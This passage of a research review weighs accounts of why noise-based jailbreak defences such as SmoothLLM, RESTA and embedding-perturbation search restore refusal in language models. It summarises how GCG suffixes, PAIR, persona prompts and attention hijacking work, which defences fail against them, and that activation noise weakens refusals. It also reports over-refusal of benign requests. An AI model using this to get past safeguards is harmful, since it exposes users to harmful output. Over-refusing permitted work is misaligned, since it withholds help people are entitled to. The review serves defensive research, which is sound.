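One possible explanation is that the displacements were large enough to overwrite the word. These models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. If an embedding has length 1 and the researcher adds 10 to any one of its numbers, that number accounts for about 99% of the new vector's squared length. Little of the original word would remain after rescaling. In a GCG or RS prompt, the last word usually belongs to the attacker's suffix, so overwriting it would damage the jailbreak, which is consistent with the fragility account.

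Changing 20 numbers in the embedding instead of one brought no extra benefit. This fits either account, because spreading a random disturbance of the same total length over more numbers does not change how far it typically moves the embedding along any particular direction.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the last word is the best target because the final token summarises the whole prompt. Its activation does so in later layers, but its embedding represents only the word itself, since the model has not yet mixed in any context. Noise in the embedding can still affect the summary that later layers build at that position. Among the other targets, words that set up the fictional story worked better than the most harmful words, as we would expect if the noise disrupts the story, but the difference was small.

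Noise in deeper layers had to be very strong and rarely produced a refusal. The researchers' explanation, that later layers amplify early noise, is plausible and would help support premise 4, but the resonance account still has a problem. The harm and refusal signals form in the deeper layers, so noise added there should be able to strengthen them directly. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so a fair test would scale the noise to their size at each layer.

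### The search and its anchor tokens

The researchers scanned 30 jailbroken prompts, six per attack, and collected about 1,000 disturbances that restored refusal. To look for patterns, they found the vocabulary token whose embedding was closest to each disturbed embedding. After weak disturbances, this was typically still the original token. Otherwise it tended to be one of a few "anchor tokens". In Vicuna and Llama-2, the fragment "oH" accounted for 52% of the converted tokens, "wohl" for 27% and "irement" for 11%. In Qwen2.5, "aquarium" accounted for 59%.

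The detector uses these anchors to search for a disturbance:

1. It takes the embedding of a token, such as the last word, and moves it towards an anchor's embedding in four steps.
2. It runs the model at each step and checks whether the reply is a denial.
3. If none of the four produces a denial, it tries the next anchor.
4. If every anchor fails, it tries random strengths between −30 and +30, narrowing the range whenever the reply is gibberish.
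5. It flags the prompt as a jailbreak at the first denial, and treats it as benign if the budget of tries runs out.

Lin and colleagues take the anchors as evidence that the embedding space has sensitive axes. If they are right, the result would fit the resonance account poorly, because moving an embedding towards a chosen target is more like steering than adding noise.

But the anchors may partly be an artefact of looking up the nearest token. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a few points are often the nearest neighbours of many others, which researchers call hubness. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) measured distances between the vectors that five language models use to choose output tokens, and found such hubs in all five. Most were "junk" tokens, such as strings of spaces or fragments of code, with no meaningful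 similarity to their neighbours. Nielsen and colleagues expect similar trends in input embeddings.

Two details of the jailbreak study support this explanation. First, about half of the converted tokens were the same token, even though the successful displacements must have pointed in many different directions if no number in the embedding mattered more than another. Second, the anchors sit in dense regions of the embedding space, and points close to the centre of the data are the most likely to become hubs.

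Lin and colleagues don't report two simple checks of whether "oH" has a special connection with refusal. One is to look up the nearest tokens for disturbances that failed to restore refusal. If half of those are also nearest to "oH", the token has no special connection. The other is to run the same search towards ordinary tokens.

To reach its final detection rate, the search needed an average of 10.5 tries on Vicuna, 2.7 on Llama-2 and 18 on Qwen2.5, roughly half as many as a brute-force scan. To reach nine tenths of that rate, it needed 4.5, 1.3 and 4.6, only slightly fewer than the scan's 4.6, 1.6 and 5.6. Most detectable jailbreaks could therefore be detected in a few tries without a guided search. The comparison labels the new method "random search", which is also the name of its second stage, so it may not test the anchors at all.

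### How many jailbreaks the search detected

The detection rate is the share of successful jailbreak prompts for which the search found a denial. The false-alarm rates come from AlpacaEval and IFEval, two collections of ordinary instructions.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | RS | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms (AlpacaEval, IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 1%, 0% |
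| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0%, 0% |

The results are impressive, but they do not match the claim that a suitable disturbance always exists for a jailbreak and never for a benign prompt. The search missed between a third and a half of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. A longer search might find refusals for those too, since the detection rate was still rising between 50 and 300 tries. The claim about benign prompts cannot be strictly true, because the search wrongly flagged 1% or 2% of them in three of the six tests.

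The finding that some disturbance always works is also weaker than it sounds, because a large enough search can make even a rare event almost certain to occur at least once. If each of 1,201 independent tries had a 0.2% chance of producing a denial, there would be a 91% chance of at least one denial. Results at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

Llama-2's perfect scores for GCG and PAIR may be based on very few prompts. In the researchers' main comparison, GCG succeeded on Llama-2 without a defence only 3% of the time and PAIR 0%, so there were hardly any successful attacks to detect.

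The PAIR results appear to conflict with *HARC*, which found that PAIR reverses the harmfulness reading in Llama-3.1-8B. If the same happened in Vicuna, noise would have had no harm signal to amplify, yet the search detected every PAIR prompt in that model. However, in Qwen2.5-7B, the only model both studies tested, *HARC* found that PAIR prompts kept moderate to high readings for both harmfulness and refusal. The 87% detection rate in Qwen2.5-7B is therefore compatible with resonance, but nobody has published these readings for Vicuna or Llama-2.

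The researchers also let PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo adapt their prompts to the defended model. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna, from 10% to 17% on Llama-2 and from 29% to 30% on Qwen2.5. PAIR's success rate never exceeded 4%. Both attacks rewrite text. The study did not include an adapted version of GCG, which could use the model's internals to look for prompts that still work under many disturbances.

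To protect closed models, the researchers found disturbances on an open model, converted them into the nearest words and put those words into the prompt. With one substitution per prompt, GPT-4.1 refused 33% of PAIR prompts and 18% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. When they tried many substitutions, at least one produced a refusal for 71% of PAIR prompts and 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. For Gemini-2.5, the rates rose from 27% to 83% on PAIR and from 22% to 76% on AutoDAN-Turbo. The researchers give no false-alarm rates for this version, though every extra substitution is another chance to flag a benign prompt.

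These transfers involve no noise inside the target model, which receives a prompt with a word or two changed. The researchers also tried word substitution on the open models, where it detected 71% to 85% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, compared with 52% to 68% for embedding noise. The extra tries may explain the improvement, but the result still shows that changing the text is enough to restore many refusals. A useful control would replace the same words with random ones.

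### A random draw and a successful search

The detector counts a prompt as a jailbreak if a single try produces a denial, so its detection rate is far higher than the chance of success on one try. Suppose the search makes 50 independent tries, each with the same chance *p* of producing a denial. A total false-alarm rate of 2% then requires

1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.02

which gives a *p* of about 0.04%. By the earlier threshold formula, a chance this small means that benign prompts lie about 3.4 noise widths below the refusal threshold, where one noise width is σ. The same calculation gives a distance for each detection rate:

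| Prompts | Flagged within 50 tries | Chance per try | Distance below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (IFEval, Llama-2) | 2% | 0.04% | 3.4σ |
| AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5 | 52% | 1.5% | 2.2σ |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5 | 87% | 4.0% | 1.8σ |
| GCG on Vicuna | 99% | 8.8% | 1.4σ |

On these assumptions, a single random disturbance would restore refusal less than 10% of the time, even for an attack that the search detects almost every time. The detector works because repeated tries magnify a modest difference between jailbroken and benign prompts, which is also why it can flag a prompt after one refusal. But in the earlier worked example, where benign requests were only about 1.5 noise widths below the threshold, the same rule blocked 76% of them over 20 runs.

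These distances are rough estimates. If every try on a given prompt had the same outcome, the chance per try would be the full 2%, and benign prompts would be only 2.1 noise widths below the threshold. Prompts also differ, so a few benign ones probably lie close to the threshold and most lie much further away. The search counts suggest that jailbroken prompts vary just as widely. Llama-2 needed only 2.7 tries on average, which corresponds to a chance of about 38% per try if the chance is constant.

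More fundamentally, the tries were not random draws from one distribution, because the anchors came from disturbances that had already worked on jailbroken prompts and the second stage changed its range as it ran. The earlier tests of random directions suggested that the choice of disturbance matters. Similarly, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a model's learned refusal direction controlled refusal, while a random direction of the same size did not.

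The distance to refusal also depends heavily on the search method. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short strings that make safety systems reject harmless requests. They started from openly unsafe text, used the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, and then removed the less important tokens. Suffixes averaging 28 characters made Vicuna-7B reject 99.9% of harmless requests across several kinds of task. When they allowed only English words and excluded a list of toxic ones, the model still rejected 98%.

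A harmless prompt may therefore be several noise widths from refusal in random directions but very close to it in a well-chosen one. The low false-alarm rates of Lin and colleagues depend on a search that is strong enough to find refusals for jailbreaks but too weak to find those that Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary requests. A larger budget or a better search would not necessarily improve the detector.

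### Harmless requests that sound harmful

AlpacaEval and IFEval mostly test how well a model follows everyday instructions. Few of these requests resemble ones a model would refuse, so they are an easy test for false alarms. Harder cases would include XSTest's safe questions that sound dangerous and benign requests inside jailbreak templates.

Lin and colleagues do not report false alarms on *JailbreakBench*, even though it pairs each harmful request with a benign one. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and the benign one asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Chao and colleagues found that Llama-2 without any defence refuses more than 60% of these benign requests, whereas Vicuna refuses 9%. A rule that flags a prompt if the model refuses even once could block many of the remaining benign requests for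 a model that refuses as readily as Llama-2.

The easy tests can be misleading. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two other defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of questions from standard science, mathematics and programming collections, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Noise could also make a model refuse anything that looks like a damaged jailbreak. An early version of the detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* had a similar problem. It fired on 78% of benign requests inside a jailbreak wrapper, evidently because it had learned to recognise the wrapper. After the researchers added difficult benign examples, it fired on none. To support premise 5, the embedding search would have to find noise that doesn't make the model refuse benign requests in the same templates.

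### Averaging over random noise instead of searching

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence called RESTA. Its noise is closer to the noise in the threshold model because RESTA never selects a disturbance that succeeded. It makes ten copies of the prompt and adds independent noise to the embeddings of all the user's tokens in each one. It then chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by a vote across the copies. The model generates the rest of the reply from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. The method relies on the fact that a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

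The researchers compared four kinds of noise. Ordinary noise changes every number in an embedding independently. "Hard" noise only stretches, shrinks or reverses the embedding. "Soft" noise changes large numbers more than small ones, and orthogonal noise has no component along the embedding.

As ordinary noise rose from σ = 0.01 to 0.04, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from nearly its undefended level of 94% to zero. Soft noise produced a similar fall between σ = 0.5 and 2.5. The two ranges are closer when measured by the total length of the noise. Ordinary noise affects all 5,120 numbers in a Vicuna-13B embedding at full strength, so its total length is about 72σ, or 0.7 to 2.9 over that range, while the typical length of soft noise is σ. The total size of the noise therefore seems to matter more than the size of the change to each number.

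Lin and colleagues compare RESTA with their own search. For Vicuna, they give these attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | RESTA | Searched disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 2% | 1% |
| PAIR | 69% | 30% | 0% |
| RS | 89% | 44% | 11% |
| I-FSJ | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% | 44% | 26% |

The search does better than RESTA against every attack, and it lowers Vicuna's AlpacaEval score only from 61.5 to 61.2, while RESTA's score is 50.3. The comparison is not entirely even, though. The RESTA figures for GCG, PAIR and RS match those of Hase and colleagues, who started from undefended success rates of 94%, 84% and 96%. Their 44% for RS also came from a different noise setting, with an AlpacaEval score of 59.2, so RESTA can achieve that result with a much smaller loss in AlpacaEval score than the comparison suggests.

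A lower attack success rate also means different things for the two defences. For the search, only denials count, and the attack success rates follow from the detection rates. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds on 75% of requests to Vicuna and the search misses 35% of those successes, which leaves 26%. For RESTA, a language model judged whether each reply was safe or unsafe, so a garbled or irrelevant reply could count as a success for the defence. This is a real concern because the noise level that cut GCG's success to 9% also cut Vicuna's score for following instructions on IFEval from 47% to 31%.

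RESTA's voting rule tests the resonance account more strongly than its success rates do. If noise only lifts a fixed, below-threshold signal, a majority vote should suppress most of the refusals. In the earlier worked example, at the noise level that works best for a single run, six or more of ten copies would refuse the jailbroken request only about 3% of the time. Later tokens don't give the noise another chance to lift the signal over the threshold, because RESTA draws the noise once per copy and keeps it.

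RESTA cut GCG's success from 94% to 2%. To change that many votes, noise must usually have moved the copies away from compliance, rather than occasionally pushing one of them over a threshold. This suggests that the noise disabled the suffix, as the fragility account predicts. But many of the replies counted as safe may have been nonsense, or refusals may have won with fewer than half the votes because the compliant copies split between openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Counting how many of the ten copies refuse at each noise level would show which explanation is right, and would also provide the curve for random noise that is missing from the search.

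## Whether noise strengthens recognition or breaks the jailbreak

Experiments that alter a prompt's text are easier to interpret than those that add noise to its embeddings, because researchers know which characters they changed. The text experiments also provide the best evidence for the fragility account.

### Altering the characters of a suffix

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed an early defence that works in four steps:

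1. Make several copies of the prompt, typically ten.
2. Change a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and let a judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote and return a random reply from the winning side.

The defence can insert extra characters into the prompt, swap existing characters for random ones, or patch it by overwriting one unbroken stretch. It alters the whole prompt because it cannot detect where a suffix begins.

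The idea came from a simpler experiment, in which the researchers altered only the suffixes that GCG had found. Intact suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters, or about ten characters, cut the attack success rate below 1% for some kinds of change. (These were insertions and patches according to the paper's text, but swaps according to a caption.) A few random edits can therefore disable a suffix that takes GCG about 256,000 queries to find.

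The full defence also brought GCG's success rate below 1% on both models when it used swaps and more than six copies. It was less effective against PAIR, whose success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for how often the defence succeeds. They assumed that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning the jailbreak fails if *k* or more of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise.

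For example, a prompt might have 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, with *k* equal to 8. Swapping 10% of the characters changes 16 of them, about nine of which are in the suffix on average. At least eight suffix characters change in about 78% of copies. If each copy has a 78% chance of breaking the jailbreak, at least five of ten copies will break it about 99% of the time.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna, using GCG and PAIR attacks based on 500 harmful prompts. They found no sharp cutoff at any *k*. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed, and some attacks survived many changes. For GCG on Llama-2 with swaps, they fitted the curve

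attack success rate = 0.292 · exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

where *k* is now the number of changed characters. They fitted a similar curve for patches, and the two give these success rates:

| Characters changed | Swaps | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 21% |
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

Their replacement assumption, "(k, ε)-unstable", allows the jailbreak to survive *k* or more changes with probability at most ε. If a defender accepts a 5% risk, the curve for swaps gives a *k* of 6, and the curve for patches gives 28. Patches cannot guarantee a 4% limit, because that curve levels off at about 4.3%.

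Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the decline by supposing that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each swap has the same independent chance of hitting one, the share of attacks that still work shrinks by a constant factor with every swap. The fitted curve implies that this chance is about 31%, excluding the 1.3% of attacks that survive regardless.

The shape of this curve favours the fragility account. In the threshold model, weak noise rarely bridges the gap to the threshold, so recovery should start slowly and then speed up. The fitted curve instead falls fastest at the first changed character. But this evidence is weak. A single changed character can alter several tokens, so it may not count as weak noise. The two curves also disagree at zero changes, where the prompts are identical, so they are least reliable near zero, which is the most important region for this comparison.

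### Lower attack success is not restored refusal

In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) counted refusals separately from replies that were merely useless, which the attack success rate does not do. They checked replies by hand and did not count a defence as successful when the model only said it had difficulty understanding the question.

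They collected GCG prompts that had jailbroken Vicuna-13B, based on 50 harmful requests, and applied SmoothLLM at four noise levels:

| Characters changed | Model recognised the harm and refused | Model said it did not understand | Remaining replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 15% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 30% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The model recognised the harm and refused far more often at 5% noise than at 30%. At 30%, a five-letter word has only a 17% chance of surviving intact, so the model can no longer read most of the request. Someone who measured only attack success would still choose 30%, because no attack succeeded at that level.

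Judges can also make the opposite mistake. Robey and colleagues found that the model often responded to heavily altered prompts by saying the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several judges count such replies as jailbreaks. The same useless reply can therefore make a defence look better or worse than it is, depending on the judge.

The 86% refusal rate at 5% is hard to explain if noise lifts a fixed, weak signal, but easy to explain if noise breaks most copies of the suffix. Under the threshold model, in which noise lifts a weak signal, each noisy copy would refuse at most half the time, so five or more of ten copies would refuse in at most 62% of votes. At the best noise level for a single run in the worked example, they would do so in only about 11%.

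Self-denoised smoothing, which Ji and colleagues propose, adds a repair step. It replaces random words with masks, has the model fill them in, and then runs it on the repaired prompts. Against the GCG prompts, the model refused 92% of the time with 5% of words masked and 100% with 15% or 30%. It never replied that it did not understand. The repaired prompts are supposed to be fluent text, with little random noise left to strengthen recognition. But the repair probably replaces parts of the nonsense suffix with ordinary words, which would break the jailbreak.

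On PAIR attacks, SmoothLLM's refusal rate rose from 62% to 72% as the share of changed characters increased from 5% to 15%, then fell to 54% at 30%. With self-denoised smoothing, refusals kept rising over the same range of noise levels, from 52% to 86%. The fall under SmoothLLM therefore probably reflects unreadable prompts, although its results resemble the inverted U of stochastic resonance. At the highest noise level, the model replied in 24% of cases that it did not understand.

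These percentages may overstate the effect of noise on PAIR, because the researchers selected prompts that had already succeeded once, and some might have failed on a second attempt without noise. Rerunning the unaltered prompts would show how many.

### Attacks carried by meaning

A reader can still follow "You are a retired chemist in a spy novel" after a tenth of its letters are changed. The same change to a GCG suffix destroys the exact character sequence the attack depends on. Jailbreaks that work through meaning therefore help distinguish the two accounts. If the fragility account is right, random characters should rarely restore refusal in these cases, because they leave the persona or story intact. They still might under the resonance account, if the model recognises the harm and is close to refusing.

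Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy published the most direct test, *Breaking the Assumptions*, in August 2026. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including roleplays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. They ran these on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without defences. For each defence, they first stated its underlying assumption and predicted what would happen if that assumption failed. The table gives attack success rates for the only two models that complied with any of the prompts when undefended, and the average over all six.

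| Defence | Assumption | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break the attack | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes a plain harmful request | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Filling in masked words washes out the attack | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
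| Perplexity filter | Attack text is statistically unusual | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

None of these assumptions held up well. Erase-and-Check produced the same average success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, so the attack was not confined to an ending that could be removed. The perplexity measure, which scores how unlikely a text is, never flagged a prompt in 3,000 records. Self-denoised smoothing halved successful attacks on Granite but not on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues argue that a model asked to fill the gaps in a persona prompt tends to rebuild the persona.

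They also tested a monitor that looks for harmful intent building up over four turns of conversation. It missed 88% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks. The monitor relies on turns looking more harmful once an attack begins, but the attacks split the request into turns that each looked innocent.

The SmoothLLM result is the most relevant to the question of noise. The average includes four models that refused every prompt without a defence, so noise had no refusals to restore in them. In Phi-4 and Granite together, 80 of 200 attacks succeeded without a defence and 87 succeeded with SmoothLLM. Changing 10% of the characters therefore gave no overall benefit against these attacks.

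Pratap and colleagues suggest that noise weakened refusal in Phi-4 because the altered text looked less like the requests developers had trained it to refuse. The rise in its attack success rate from 24% to 38% is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest of 30 comparisons between defended and undefended models, and the researchers did not correct for this. Some of the differences must also be variation between runs, because Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter, which only blocks prompts and so cannot make a model more willing to comply.

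SmoothLLM's failure here fits the fragility account, but it doesn't rule out resonance, because a majority vote hides refusals by a minority of copies. It would help to know how many of the ten copies refused each prompt. If two or three copies regularly refused prompts that the model had accepted without noise, resonance would remain possible. If none did, the prompts would be too far from the threshold for this noise to matter.

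Under semantic smoothing, seven reworded copies of the same prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken, so small changes in wording rarely moved a prompt from compliance to refusal. This suggests that most of the jailbroken prompts were not close to the threshold. But rewording differs from adding random characters, and it may have changed the prompts too little to reveal a nearby threshold.

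Under the fragility account, noise should also work better against PAIR than against roleplay, and the evidence somewhat supports this. Character noise restored at least some refusals against PAIR in Ji and colleagues' experiment, but none overall against the mostly handwritten prompts in the audit. However, the two studies used different models and judges, and Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna only from 69% to 55%.

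### Observations that would separate the accounts

The two accounts disagree about where noise should work, what it changes inside the model and which prompts should recover.

| Question | Resonance account | Fragility account | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does noise restore refusal? | On the request as well as on the jailbreak text | Mainly on the jailbreak text | Indirect, and mostly favours fragility |
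| What differs in the noisy runs that refuse? | The harm signal happens to be stronger | The jailbreak text has less influence | No published measurement under random noise |
| Which prompts recover most easily? | Those closest to the refusal threshold | Those that depend on the most easily damaged text | Some measurements of distance, but none with random noise |

No published experiment seems to have added the same amount of noise to the request alone and to the jailbreak text alone. Lin and colleagues came close when they tested which tokens to disturb, but disturbing the words that set up a fictional story worked only slightly better than disturbing the most harmful words.

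SmoothLLM's patches provide another clue, because a patch can land entirely on the request. The Vicuna prompts averaged 179 characters, including a 106-character suffix, so a patch covering 10% of the prompt misses the suffix about 35% of the time. When Robey and colleagues used two copies, GCG's success rate was 40% with patches and 14% with swaps, which are spread over the whole prompt. An attack succeeds in this test only if both copies are jailbroken, so if the copies are independent and the prompts are alike, a single copy is jailbroken about 63% of the time with patches and 37% with swaps. The 26-point difference is roughly what we would expect if noise on the request does little by itself.

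Researchers could record the refusal signal in many noisy copies of the same prompt to see what noise changes inside the model. If noise only adds random variation, the signal should spread out around an unchanged average, and the model should refuse the copies whose signal happened to land above the threshold. If noise breaks the jailbreak, the average should rise towards its value for the plain request. The researchers could also measure the harm signal at the request to check whether it had changed.

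*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a suffix is more likely to work on a new request if it pushes activations further from the refusal direction. The most successful suffixes strongly suppressed the refusal signal, while the least successful barely changed it. The next step would be to test whether refusal also returns at lower noise levels when the prompt's push is smaller. That result would not by itself prove resonance, because it also takes less damage to stop a weak jailbreak from working.

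Kwon provides a rare measurement of how ordinary sampling randomness affects a jailbreak. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 did not restore the refusals that the forced opening "Sure, here is" had removed, so this attack seems to leave the model well below the refusal threshold. Adding the harm direction to the activations during the reply restored refusal for 50% of requests, but sampling reduced this to 21%.

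The distance also depended on the forced words. A push that restored refusal in 86% of cases after "Sure," did so in only 6% to 12% after a long opening that promised a detailed guide. With the standard opening, a push half as strong restored no refusals. These results support the idea of a threshold, but they come from a push in a chosen direction rather than from noise.

### A mixed account

Noise might also restore refusal by removing whatever suppresses it, so that the model's intact recognition of harm leads it to refuse. This mixed account explains why breaking the jailbreak produces a refusal rather than some other reply, and it doesn't require noise to amplify anything.

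In the worked example, the jailbroken request has a signal of 0.6 and the threshold for refusal is 1. Suppose the 0.6 is the sum of a harm signal of 1.5 and a suppression of −0.9 from the jailbreak text. Noise that destroys half of the suppression raises the total to 1.05, so the model refuses every time. Random variation around 0.6 could not make it refuse every time.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found this kind of suppression when it compared one optimised, GCG-style suffix with random suffixes of the same length on 128 harmful requests. In Qwen 1.8B, the refusal signal stayed high with the random suffixes, but the optimised suffix lowered it close to the level for harmless requests. The attention heads that normally contribute most to refusal also shifted their attention from the request to the optimised suffix. Scrambling an optimised suffix makes it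 more like a random one, which should return the heads' attention to the request.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested this mechanism on a much larger scale. In 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens just before the reply. Nearly all the attacks then failed, although the suffix remained in the prompt and the researchers had added nothing to the harm signal. When they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

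They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last token before the reply. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output came from the GCG suffix and almost none from the harmful request. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more. Random text and handwritten instructions to cooperate contributed much less. This mechanism may therefore be specific to optimised suffixes, which would help explain why character noise works so well against GCG and so poorly against stories and personas.

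Kwon's experiments on forced openings separate the two parts of the mixed account. Blocking attention from the first few generated tokens to the forced words raised refusals from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked instead, the refusal rate was about 1%. Blocking attention to the forced words also reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, so breaking the jailbreak does not depend on a safety mechanism.

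When the block made compliance less likely, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. The mixed account predicts this difference, but the result does not show that the model refused because it recognised the harm.

Other results suggest that recognition helps restore refusal, but that a large enough disturbance can restore it without recognition. When Kwon added the harm direction throughout the reply, refusal returned in 48% of cases. Random directions of the same strength restored it in 14% of cases on average, with individual directions ranging from 0% to 60%. But replacing the activation at the start of the reply with the average for benign requests restored refusal in every case. That replacement cannot have strengthened the harm signal, so it must have worked by breaking the forced continuation.

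The mixed account is close to the fragility account, and it may be impossible to tell them apart from replies alone when the jailbreak is an optimised suffix. Their predictions differ for jailbreaks that weaken recognition itself, such as CodeAttack. If noise removes only the suppression, refusal should not return, because little recognition remains to trigger it. If noise damages the disguise enough for the model to read the plain request, recognition should recover, and then refusal. Researchers could test this by measuring the harm signal before and after altering the code.

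Neither account gives randomness a special role, so deleting the suffix or blocking its influence should restore refusal at least as well as scrambling it. Support for the resonance account would require a case where random variation restores refusal while the jailbreak text keeps its full influence on the model. None of the experiments on altered text has shown this.

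## What noise does when no jailbreak is present

According to the fragility account, noise restores refusal by damaging the jailbreak. Plain harmful requests contain no jailbreak to damage, so adding noise to them is a useful check on the threshold model. They usually lie above the refusal threshold, so the threshold model predicts that noise will lower their refusal rate towards one half.

### How noise weakens ordinary refusals

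Noise makes models refuse less often even when no jailbreak is present. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz reported in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) that adding Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models raised harmful outputs by up to 27%. Deeper safety training gave no extra protection, and the models' step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. Without a starting rate, it is hard to tell whether the 27% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, so a model that starts at 10% could end at either 12.7% or 37%.

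In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give absolute rates. They added noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B while it responded to harmful requests from HarmBench. They scaled the noise to the natural spread of the activations, so at a relative level of 0.10 the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the activations'. The table gives the share of replies that did not open with a standard refusal phrase, the shares that two classifiers judged harmful, and the average score on 11 general tests.

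| Relative noise level | No refusal phrase | Harmful, by HarmBench's classifier | Unsafe, by Llama Guard | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 67.8% |
| Weakest | 16.5% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.08 | 23.7% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 60.6% |
| 0.10 | 31.5% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 56.9% |
| Strongest | 56.0% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 51.8% |

Up to a noise level of 0.10, all three measures of harm rise together, so the model does seem to give more harmful answers. At the strongest level, the share of replies without a refusal phrase jumps to 56%, but HarmBench's classifier labels slightly fewer replies harmful, which suggests that many of the extra non-refusals are too confused to help anyone. Llama Guard labels 62.7% of replies unsafe, more than the share without a refusal phrase, so it must have flagged some replies that open with a refusal. Either the model refused and then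 answered anyway, or Llama Guard misread damaged text.

At the strongest noise level, the refusal rate is 44%, which is also below the 50% that the threshold model predicts, perhaps because some of the non-refusals were gibberish.

Noise in the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned during training, had a similar effect. At the strongest level of weight noise, 28.3% of replies had no refusal phrase and the general score fell to 59.9%.

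### Two explanations for the lost refusals

The threshold reading is that noise sometimes pushes a strong refusal signal below the threshold, whereas the damage reading treats refusal as a fragile trained behaviour that noise disrupts along with everything else the model does.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) supports the damage reading. It reports that small shifts in activations can make safety-trained models give unsafe answers, and argues that current training teaches refusal superficially, without changing the underlying representations enough. If so, refusal should be easier to damage than abilities acquired during the model's much longer initial training. Shahani and colleagues' finding that reasoning survives also supports this. In Llama-3-8B, however, refusal did not clearly fail before general abilities did. The weakest noise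 lowered scores on the general tests by 2.8 points and raised the rate of non-refusals by 3.2 points.

The type of disturbance also matters. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. When Liu and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits, the general score fell by 2.5 points, about as much as under the weakest activation noise. But non-refusals rose by 9.5 points, three times as much as under that noise, so refusal doesn't simply decline in step with general ability.

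The threshold reading has a problem, which is that the noise barely moves activations along the refusal direction. Random noise spreads over every dimension, so a relative level of 0.10 typically pushes Llama-3-8B's activations along that direction by only about 0.16% of their length. Even added up over all 32 layers, independent noise would push them by less than 1%. Unless later layers amplify it, such a push seems too small to undo a firm refusal.

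Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for 100 more steps on safety data. Non-refusals fell from 13.3% to 7.3% without noise and from 31.5% to 26.4% at a noise level of 0.10. Noise therefore added about 18 percentage points before the extra training and 19 after it.

The threshold model can predict this result if we assume that requests differ in how far they lie above the threshold. Let the average distance be μ and the spread of distances τ, with a normal distribution. Then

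non-refusals without noise = Q(μ/τ)

non-refusals with noise = Q(μ/√(τ² + σ²))

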